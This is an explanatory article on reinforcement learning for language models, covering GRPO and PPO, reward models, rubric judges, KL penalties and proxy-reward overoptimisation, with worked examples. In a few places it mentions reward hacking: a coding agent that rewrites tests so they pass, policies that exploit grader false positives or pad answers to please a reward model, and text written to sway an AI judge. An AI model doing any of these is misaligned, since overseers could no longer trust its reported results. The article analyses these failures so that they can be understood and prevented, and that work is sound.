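# Does more reinforcement learning always improve a language model? The returns to further training and the limits of proxy rewards

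## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and three ways further training can fail

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and, in most cases, to imitate example answers that people wrote.

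A known weakness of reinforcement learning is that the score used in training is almost never what the developers care about. They care about the true reward, which is how good a response is by their own standard, but usually nobody can measure that directly. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, which is an easier-to-measure score that stands in for the true reward. Further training tends to raise the proxy reward, but it may not raise the true reward.

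### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model is usually called the policy, and the version from before reinforcement learning began is called the reference policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a typical training step. For each prompt in a batch, the model generates a group of responses (64 in that paper), which differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A scoring procedure gives each response a number. The algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make the token sequences in better-scored responses more probable and those in worse-scored responses less probable. The updated model generates the responses for the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

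The model's only feedback in this loop is the score, and no one shows it a good answer. Training therefore makes whatever raised the score more common, whether that was sound reasoning or a confident tone.

Judging whether a response scored well requires a baseline, since a score of 0.6 may be good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in the early systems, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the score. A response's advantage is roughly the amount by which its score exceeds that prediction, and PPO reinforces the response in proportion. PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set limit (say, 20 per cent) since sampling, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. The value model adds substantially to the computation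 PPO requires. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is often as large as the policy itself.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. The other responses to the same prompt supply the baseline. For response i in a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

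Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If a model writes four responses to a maths problem and only the first is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in the correct response gets the same upward push, including tokens that did not contribute to the correct answer.

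If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 produce exactly the same advantages as the first example. If that difference of 0.01 was noise in the scoring procedure, the policy learns from the noise as strongly as from the first example's scores.

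### Where the score comes from

People find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and the oldest of the common reward sources builds on this. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure, annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Developers then train a reward model to predict the picks. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the picks:

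P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the weights that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, so adding five points to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

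A reward model is only a proxy for what users want, for several reasons. It predicts what annotators chose in a controlled labelling task, and Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that these choices are at best correlated with what users later want. Annotators also disagree, and a single score per response hides their disagreement. The most serious problem for long training is that the reward model was trained on responses from an earlier policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of response that were rare or absent in its data, and Liu and colleagues stress that good accuracy on familiar responses does not guarantee good accuracy on these.

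Some tasks allow the use of a checker (called a verifier in the literature), a program or model that accepts or rejects a response without estimating preferences. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with a key, and for code, it runs tests. A checker is usually much closer to the true reward than a reward model is, but it is still a proxy. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, tests cover only some inputs, and a pass doesn't measure safety or tone.

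The grading program can also misread an answer, a problem that Verma (2026) discusses at length in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training. Before the program can compare an answer with the key, it has to find the answer in the text. A rule that takes the last number in the response may pick up an intermediate result. A comparison of character strings rejects "1/2" when the key has "0.5". Wrong rejections like that one train the policy to format answers the way the parser expects. A wrong acceptance can do more damage if it is an exploitable false positive, meaning one the policy can learn to trigger. Developers sometimes create a similar opening by adding a small reward for correct formatting. Verma recommends giving this reward only when the answer is also right, because otherwise a policy that cannot yet solve the problems can still collect it.

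Most open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that marks each response against a rubric written for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation, which adds the weights of the desirable criteria the response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for stating the maximum dose, and −2 for recommending a needless antibiotic. A response that says when to see a doctor, omits the dose and doesn't recommend the antibiotic earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also considers giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*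 (2026) uses a deterministic program to check criteria wherever the relevant content can be extracted and matched, and uses the judge only for the rest.

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it does not meet. Even if the judge makes no errors, the rubric may omit qualities that matter, so a response can meet every criterion and still be worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues call these problems verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. The distinction is useful because a better judge fixes only verifier failure.

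### How far the policy has moved

The longer training runs, the less the policy's responses resemble those on which anyone tested the proxy. The standard measure of this drift is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, x for a prompt and y for a response. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y that π writes, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

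Divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for identical policies. If a policy stops producing half of the reference policy's responses (half by probability) and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the probability of each remaining response doubles, and the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Contributions add up over tokens, so an average shift of 0.01 nats per token, hardly visible in any one sentence, comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, so a policy that has moved 5 nats may be better or worse than the reference.

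Many training runs penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model. They maximise the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r / β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, if one response scores a point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. *DeepSeekMath* used such a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. Some later GRPO runs omit it, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a rule-based checker. Those runs still use clipping, which restrains each update but doesn't limit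 the total drift over many updates.

It is also possible to optimise against a proxy without training anything. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure amounts to a new policy, and the standard formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each response a rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. The rank of a single random response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that averaging the logarithm of that density over the distribution of the highest rank gives the formula. For n = 16, the result is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly after that: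 a thousand draws give 5.9 nats and sixty thousand give about 10.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. They illustrate this with a model that has only two possible responses, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, but its divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat, and when ties in the score are rare. Long free-text answers scored by a reward model mostly meet these conditions, but pass/fail scores do not, because all the passing responses tie.

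### Gold rewards

Researchers studying the gap between proxy and true reward cannot measure the true reward directly. Human judgements could approximate it, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this is expensive, because the effects are small and tracing a curve takes many measurements, each based on many labels.

To get around this problem, they replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model costs almost nothing to run. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which they did not use as a training reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)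 uses the same design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

In this set-up the experimenters define the gold reward as correct, so errors in it cannot distort the measurements, but how well the results carry over to people remains uncertain. Other experiments use a gold reward that is only better than the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, evaluate with a panel of three frontier models from different developers, which they describe as a stronger reference rather than ground truth. If the training judge and the panel make the same errors, a policy that exploits those errors will appear to have improved.

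### Saturation, training collapse and overoptimisation

A chart of reward against training steps can show two lines, one for the proxy reward and one for the true reward, or for a gold reward used in its place. Both lines rise while training goes well.

In saturation, both lines climb and then level off together, and the gap between them stays about the same. The reward may be entirely sound. According to Verma, the plateau occurs because training has already reinforced nearly all the success the model was capable of on those tasks. Further steps waste computing time but do no harm.

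In training collapse the lines also stay together, but they drop, or they level off early, well below what the policy could have reached. A frequent cause is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different continuations, and reinforcing one response always takes probability from others. If that happens too fast, the policy ends up writing near-copies of a single response, the scores within each group become identical, the advantages go to zero, and the policy stops trying anything new. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) treats a moderate early fall in entropy as normal and a rapid fall towards zero as a warning. Researchers disagree about what causes entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists proposals that attribute it to PPO's clipping, the model's architecture or the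 dynamics of training, and argues that it does not depend on any particular algorithm. Training can also collapse through numerical instability, which a badly chosen clipping limit is enough to cause. None of this requires an error in the reward, so a policy trained directly on the true reward could still collapse.

The two lines aren't enough to tell a collapsed run from a saturated one. Verma suggests comparing the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. In a saturated run the scores still differ, though their average has levelled off at a ceiling, while in a collapsed run the responses in each group began getting the same score early in training. This is a rough guide, because a policy that solves every problem 95 per cent of the time will get all eight responses right in about two thirds of its groups of eight, even when nothing is wrong.

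In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while, slows, peaks and then falls. Experiments with gold rewards have measured this pattern. It occurs because the policy has left the proxy's reliable region, the set of policies or outputs for which a higher proxy reward still goes with a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy has improved at the proxy even on new prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same proxy will not reveal the problem.

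Real runs can fall between these patterns. The true reward may level off while the proxy is still rising. This does no harm yet, but the true reward may have peaked and be about to fall.

In ordinary training, people see only the proxy reward line. On that line, a saturated run looks finished and a collapsed run looks stuck or broken. An overoptimised run looks like it is still learning, so it is the most likely of the three to get more training.

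## Theory: what it means for a proxy reward to be reliable in a region

No realistic proxy reward is safe under unlimited optimisation. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider that condition far too strict to describe any proxy that developers actually use. Developers therefore need to know where a proxy can be trusted. Some researchers define that region by the data behind the reward, some by distance from the reference policy, and some by the correlation between proxy and true reward. These definitions can give different regions even in a very small example.

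### An example with three responses

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a model that can give only three responses to a prompt, here called A, B and C. Each response has a true value and a spurious score. The spurious score represents a feature, such as a confident tone, that the preference data reward but that doesn't make a response better. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

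| Response | Reference probability | True value | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 |

C is the worst response but has the highest proxy reward, 0.02 above A's. Before training, this hardly matters because the model almost never writes C. The expected true value is 0.743 and the expected proxy reward is 0.552.

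The exp(r / β) reweighting from the previous section, also called exponential tilting, gives the ideal result of training on this proxy with a KL penalty. Lowering β, the temperature, lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so it can represent harder optimisation.

For β = 0.1, we can set A's score to zero because only differences between scores matter. B's factor is then exp(−0.14 / 0.1) ≈ 0.247 and C's is exp(0.02 / 0.1) ≈ 1.221. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.490, 0.121 and 0.024, which sum to 0.635. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038. The expected true value is 0.771 × 0.9 + 0.190 × 0.6 + 0.038 × 0.4 ≈ 0.824. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following results.

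| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
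| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. The true value peaks near β = 0.035 and drops below its untrained level at about β = 0.008. As β approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only C, and the true value approaches 0.4.

A short calculation explains the peak. Let t = 1/β, so that optimising harder means raising t. Differentiating the tilted probabilities gives

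rate of change of expected proxy reward = variance of the proxy reward under the current policy

rate of change of expected true value = covariance of proxy reward and true value under the current policy

A variance is never negative, so this kind of optimisation can't lower the proxy reward. The true value rises only while the covariance is positive. At the start, most of the variation is between A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly. As training removes B, most of the remaining variation is between A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The covariance crosses zero when the true value peaks.

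C's rarity gives little protection. C becomes as probable as A when the temperature β equals C's lead over A divided by the logarithm of how many times rarer C was than A, which is 0.02 / ln(24.5) ≈ 0.0063. If C had been another 1,000 times rarer, the crossover would come at about 0.0020, lower by a factor of only about three. The size of the lead matters much more. If A and B had spurious scores of zero, C would lead by 0.10, and the expected true value would already be down to 0.47 at β = 0.02.

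### Coverage, and why held-out accuracy is not enough

A natural definition is that the proxy is reliable on outputs like those used to fit it and unreliable elsewhere. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, makes this idea precise. If no response is more than K times as probable under the policy as it is in the data, then the proxy's average squared error under the policy is at most K times its average squared error on the data. In the example, if the data come from the reference policy, K is 0.232 / 0.02 ≈ 12 at β = 0.01.

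The preference data need not come from the reference policy, though. PRISM, a preference dataset that Liu and colleagues use as a running example, contains responses from many language models, and one of its comparisons is between a response from Flan-T5-XXL and one from GPT-4. A developer could fit a reward model on such data and then use it to train a policy that writes quite differently from all of those models. When training starts, that policy has zero divergence from its reference by definition, but its responses might still be outside the data used to fit the reward model.

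Coverage also isn't sufficient. In 10,000 responses from the reference policy, C would appear about 200 times, so the data would cover it. The proxy could still overrate it, because the annotators responded to the spurious feature. More comparisons from the same annotators wouldn't fix this. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish the problem they study, a wrong reward, from the problem of missing data in offline reinforcement learning.

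A proxy reward can also be reliable without coverage. For example, a program that checks a sum has no training data, but it can correctly grade a solution unlike any its author has seen.

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are annotated pairs they did not use to fit it. Suppose that in the three-response example they draw the pairs from the reference policy, discard pairs of identical responses, and have perfectly accurate labels. About 92 per cent of the remaining pairs compare A with B, and the proxy ranks all of these correctly but gets the pairs involving C wrong. Its accuracy is therefore about 92 per cent, which would look excellent, but maximising the proxy always produces C, the worst response.

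If the developers instead drew pairs from the trained policy, the same proxy would score 80 per cent at β = 0.1, 20 per cent at β = 0.035 and under 1 per cent at β = 0.02. Nothing about the proxy has changed. Training has removed the pairs on which it was right. (With annotators who shared the proxy's liking for C, held-out accuracy could stay near 100 per cent throughout, and the test would miss the problem entirely.)

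The distribution-shift argument is that optimisation changes the distribution of responses and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the proxy's error "decision-dependent" for this reason. The reward model's scores affect which responses it has to score next, whereas predictions in ordinary supervised learning don't usually affect later inputs. Training favours responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. A test set held out before training samples only the earlier distribution of responses.

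Accuracy under the current policy is also an imperfect guide. At β = 0.035 the proxy ranks only one in five mixed pairs correctly, yet the true value is highest there because most of the policy's responses are A. Pair accuracy doesn't account for how often the policy repeats a good response or how much worse the bad one is.

### Distance from the reference policy

A divergence budget treats the proxy as reliable for every policy within, say, 5 nats of the reference policy, so developers don't have to describe the data. They can measure the divergence during training without knowing the true reward, and they can enforce the budget softly with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as discouraging the policy from exploiting weaknesses in an imperfect reward model.

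The weakness of this definition is that distance has no direction. Each of these policies is about 0.7 nats from the reference policy in the three-response example:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.620 | 0.900 |
| Tilted at β = 0.02 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| A 33%, B 33%, C 34% | 0.581 | 0.631 |

All three policies improve on the untrained proxy reward of 0.552, but one is the best policy possible and another is clearly worse than no training at all. A KL budget of 0.75 nats allows all three, while a budget of 0.5 allows none. Exact KL-penalised optimisation wouldn't produce the mixture in the last row, but real training only approximates that optimum, and the budget alone wouldn't rule the mixture out.

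It also matters whether the distance between policies measures differences in their action choices or in the situations they end up in. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two measures are equal for a model that answers one prompt with one response, but can differ for an agent that acts over many steps in an unpredictable environment. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulate. They prove that no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee against this in general. This distinction is likely to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations than for those that answer single questions.

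### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When cars behave like human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to stop a car on the on-ramp, which kept the highway moving fast and left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

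Their definition makes the original relationship precise. Let R be the true reward and S the proxy reward, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_S over the prompts and responses that the reference policy π₀ produces. Then S is a correlated proxy if

c = average under π₀ of [(S − mean of S) / σ_S] × [(R − mean of R) / σ_R]

is greater than zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the three-response example it is about 0.88. The definition places no limit on errors where the reference policy never goes, which is an advantage over definitions that assume the proxy is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. Laidlaw and colleagues found that real proxies can be wrong by very large amounts in some situations.

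They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A policy can be overoptimised without meeting this definition, because overoptimisation begins as soon as further training lowers the true reward. At β = 0.01 in the example, the true reward has fallen from 0.862 to 0.784, so the policy is overoptimised, but it hasn't hacked the reward because 0.784 is still above the untrained policy's 0.743.

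Correlation under π₀ gives no boundary by itself, because it is a single number that doesn't change as the policy moves. Laidlaw and colleagues turn it into one by combining it with a distance. They use the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average, over responses y that π writes, of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1

Write R(π) and S(π) for the average true and proxy rewards of a policy π. If π never produces anything that π₀ could not, then

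(R(π) − R(π₀)) / σ_R ≥ (1/c) × [ (S(π) − S(π₀)) / σ_S − √((1 − c²) χ²) ]

The left side is the gain in true reward. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is the most that error in the proxy could have contributed to that gain. If the first term is larger than the second, the true reward must have risen.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π₀, and call them z_S and z_R. The difference e = z_S − c·z_R is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward under π₀. Its mean under π₀ is 0 and its variance is 1 + c² − 2c² = 1 − c². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can raise the mean of e by at most √((1 − c²) χ²). The mean of z_S under π therefore exceeds c times the mean of z_R by at most this amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

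A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/c, because the gain in proxy reward is limited by how far the policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right-hand side cannot exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − c²)) / c. That multiplier is about 0.59 for c = 0.88 and 0.27 for c = 0.5.

In the three-response example, the lower bound on true value is close to the actual value. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.799 and the actual value is 0.824. At β = 0.01 they are 0.782 and 0.784. At β = 0.005 they are 0.542 and 0.555, both below the untrained level. Chi-squared divergence also separates policies that KL divergence cannot. The tilted policy at β = 0.02 and the mixture that produces C 34 per cent of the time both have a KL divergence of 0.7 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are 1.1 and 5.2. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages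 the ratio itself, so chi-squared rises far more when a rare response becomes seventeen times as common, as C does in the mixture.

For long responses, the same sensitivity makes the bound weak. Suppose the proxy's scores follow a bell curve under the reference policy and training tilts the policy towards high scores. A gain of g standard deviations then produces a KL divergence of g²/2 nats, but a χ² divergence of exp(g²) − 1. The bound stops guaranteeing an improvement in true reward once the policy has moved about 1.4 nats if the correlation is 0.9, or about 2.8 nats if it is 0.99. The policy can easily move further than that on long responses, since small shifts add up over tokens. True reward doesn't have to decline beyond that point, so the region where the bound guarantees improvement is probably much smaller than the region where true reward actually improves.

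Even inside that region, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, because much of the proxy's variation comes from differences between situations that the policy can't control. Similarly, a language model's reward model might give high scores to every answer on easy prompts and low scores to every answer on hard ones. Its scores could then correlate highly with the true reward even if it ranked answers to the same prompt poorly, and training uses only that ranking.

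A high correlation also doesn't mean the proxy is safe to maximise. If C were a thousand times rarer, the correlation in the example would be 0.9999, and C would still have the highest proxy reward.

The bound suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 70-million-parameter reward model served as the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward. Training without a penalty lowered the median over five runs to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The two penalised medians are close, and the stronger evidence for the chi-squared penalty is its consistency across runs. When an AI judge compared the trained policies with the starting policy, one of the five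 KL runs won only 12 per cent of comparisons, while every chi-squared run won between 52 and 54 per cent. But the experimenters used gold scores to select the best strength for each penalty, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't do. They also left out a run trained directly on the gold model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

### Testing the region: the trust-region ratio

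None of these definitions involves checking whether the true reward has in fact gone up. Numerical optimisation has a method that does. Suppose an engineer wants to maximise a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the lift of a wing in a detailed simulation. A trust-region algorithm builds a cheap model of the function, often a quadratic that matches it closely near the current point, and trusts the model only within a certain radius. It finds the best step inside that radius according to the model, evaluates the real function at the new point, and calculates

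ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the model predicts a gain of 2.0 and the function rises by 1.8, the ratio is 0.9, so the algorithm takes the step and may widen the region. If the model predicts a gain of 4.0 for the next step and the function rises by only 0.4, the ratio is 0.1 and the algorithm shrinks the region. Typically, the algorithm shrinks the region when the ratio is below about 0.25 and widens it when the ratio is above about 0.75. If the function falls, the ratio is negative and the algorithm rejects the step.

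Training on a proxy reward is closely analogous, with the true reward as the function that is hard to evaluate and the proxy as the easily evaluated model of it. The ratio is the gain in true reward divided by the gain in proxy reward over some stretch of training. In the three-response example, it is about 1.9 between the untrained policy and β = 0.1, 1.5 from there to β = 0.035, and about −4 from β = 0.035 to β = 0.02. The two rewards are on different scales, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning here, but a fall from the early level or a change of sign matters.

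A numerical optimiser can evaluate the real function at every trial point, while developers training a language model need a stand-in for the true reward. The optimiser also rebuilds its model around each new point, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed during a training run. A fixed divergence budget is therefore like a trust region whose radius the developers set in advance and never tested.

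The phrase "trust region" has a different meaning in the name of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that preceded PPO. TRPO uses responses from the current policy to estimate how much reward a slightly different policy would earn. That estimate becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the one that wrote the responses, so TRPO limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. PPO replaces this explicit limit with clipping, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to keep training stable by comparing the new policy with the previous one. The penalty that keeps a policy near its reference is added separately.

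The limit in TRPO and PPO therefore moves with the policy. Small updates in the same direction can add up quickly, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If each update shifts a bell curve by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the curve is 1 nat from its starting point after ten updates and 100 nats after a hundred.

More fundamentally, TRPO and PPO predict only the proxy reward. A developer could calculate a trust-region ratio for each update by dividing the measured gain in proxy reward by the predicted gain. A ratio near 1 would show that the prediction was accurate, but it would provide no evidence about the true reward. An overoptimised run could have a ratio near 1 at every step.

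## Theory: how far a proxy can be optimised before the true reward stops rising

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that statistical patterns usually break down when someone uses them for control. People now use his name for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters for further training because the simplest mechanism slows the growth of the true reward without reversing it.

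### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the true reward plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for noise that raises the score. For example, the response with the highest reward model score out of 16 is probably good, but its score is probably too high.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy into a range where the relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it left less out. A reward model fitted to their choices may keep rewarding length beyond 200 words, and a policy trained on it may pad its answers to 600. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count verbosity among the superficial traits that policies amplify because they are easier to produce than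 better reasoning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward for a causal reason, but the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that bypasses that cause. Working code makes tests pass, so a pass is normally evidence of working code. A coding agent can also get a pass by rewriting the tests, which doesn't improve the code. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

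Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a company pays annotators per comparison and dismisses those who often disagree with the majority. An annotator in a hurry can pick the longer response every time, which usually matches the majority, and the labels then carry less information about quality. A policy that writes text to sway its AI judge seems to be another case only if the policy has a goal that differs from its developers'. If training has merely reinforced phrases that the judge overrates, there is no second party, and the case is extremal or causal Goodhart.

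The mechanisms often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation, where a prediction falls between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation beyond them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

### Independent noise halves the gain but doesn't reverse it

Let the proxy be S = R + e, where R is the true reward and e is an error. Assume that R and e are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, and measure both from their averages. To predict R from a proxy score s, choose k so that R − kS is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of R and S is Var(R), and the variance of S is Var(R) + Var(e), so

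k = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e))

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder R − kS averages zero whatever the value of S, and the expected true reward when S = s is k·s. The proxy gain splits between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. With a proxy gain of 4, the expected true gain is 2 if the variances are equal, and only 1 if the error has three times the variance of the true reward.

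As a best-of-n example, suppose R and e each have a standard deviation of 1, so that S has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the proxy by 2.5 and the true reward by 1.25. Reaching a proxy gain of 4 and a true gain of 2 takes about 250 draws. The trust-region ratio from the previous section stays at 0.5 throughout. A developer who treats the proxy gain as the gain in quality will overestimate the improvement by a factor of two, although the true reward still rises with the proxy.

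Part of this conclusion holds even if the distributions aren't normal. If the error is unrelated to the true reward R, best-of-n sampling is at least as likely to pick a response with a higher R as one with a lower R, so selection can't bring the average true reward below its starting level.

Exponential tilting gives the stronger result that independent noise never lowers the true reward, as long as the tilted policy exists. As in the previous section, the true reward changes under tilting at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy. Multiplying each probability by exp(tS) is the same as multiplying it by exp(tR) · exp(te), so R and e stay independent. The covariance is therefore the variance of R, which is never negative.

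A measured fall in true reward therefore needs some other cause, and one candidate is an error correlated with the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case. Write a for the variance of the true reward, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. Under strong selection on the proxy, the true reward's share of the proxy score approaches

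(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the earlier formula. The share is negative only if c is below −a, which means that the error falls by more than one point for every point of true reward. Their lemma rules this out by assuming that a is larger than b, because a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size. It can happen when the error variance b is larger than a. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each point of proxy gain lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point. But this proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward before any optimisation, so nobody would have chosen it. Under a normal model the true reward either rises steadily or falls steadily, so the model can't produce the rise and later fall of overoptimisation.

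Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, among responses above a proxy threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward goes to zero as the threshold rises, even while the average true reward keeps climbing. They call this benign Goodhart. The selected responses all have nearly the same proxy score, which leaves little variation for the true reward to correlate with. A fading correlation among the top-scoring responses therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has begun to do harm.

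### Errors that grow outside the training data

For the true reward to rise and then fall, the relationship between error and true reward has to change as the policy changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of model insufficiency, one form of extremal Goodhart, in which a simple formula fits a more complicated relationship well over the observed range. Suppose the quality of an answer is 6L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. A reward model that can represent only straight lines learns 3L + 2 if it is fitted to answers of 100 and 200 words.

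| Length (words) | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
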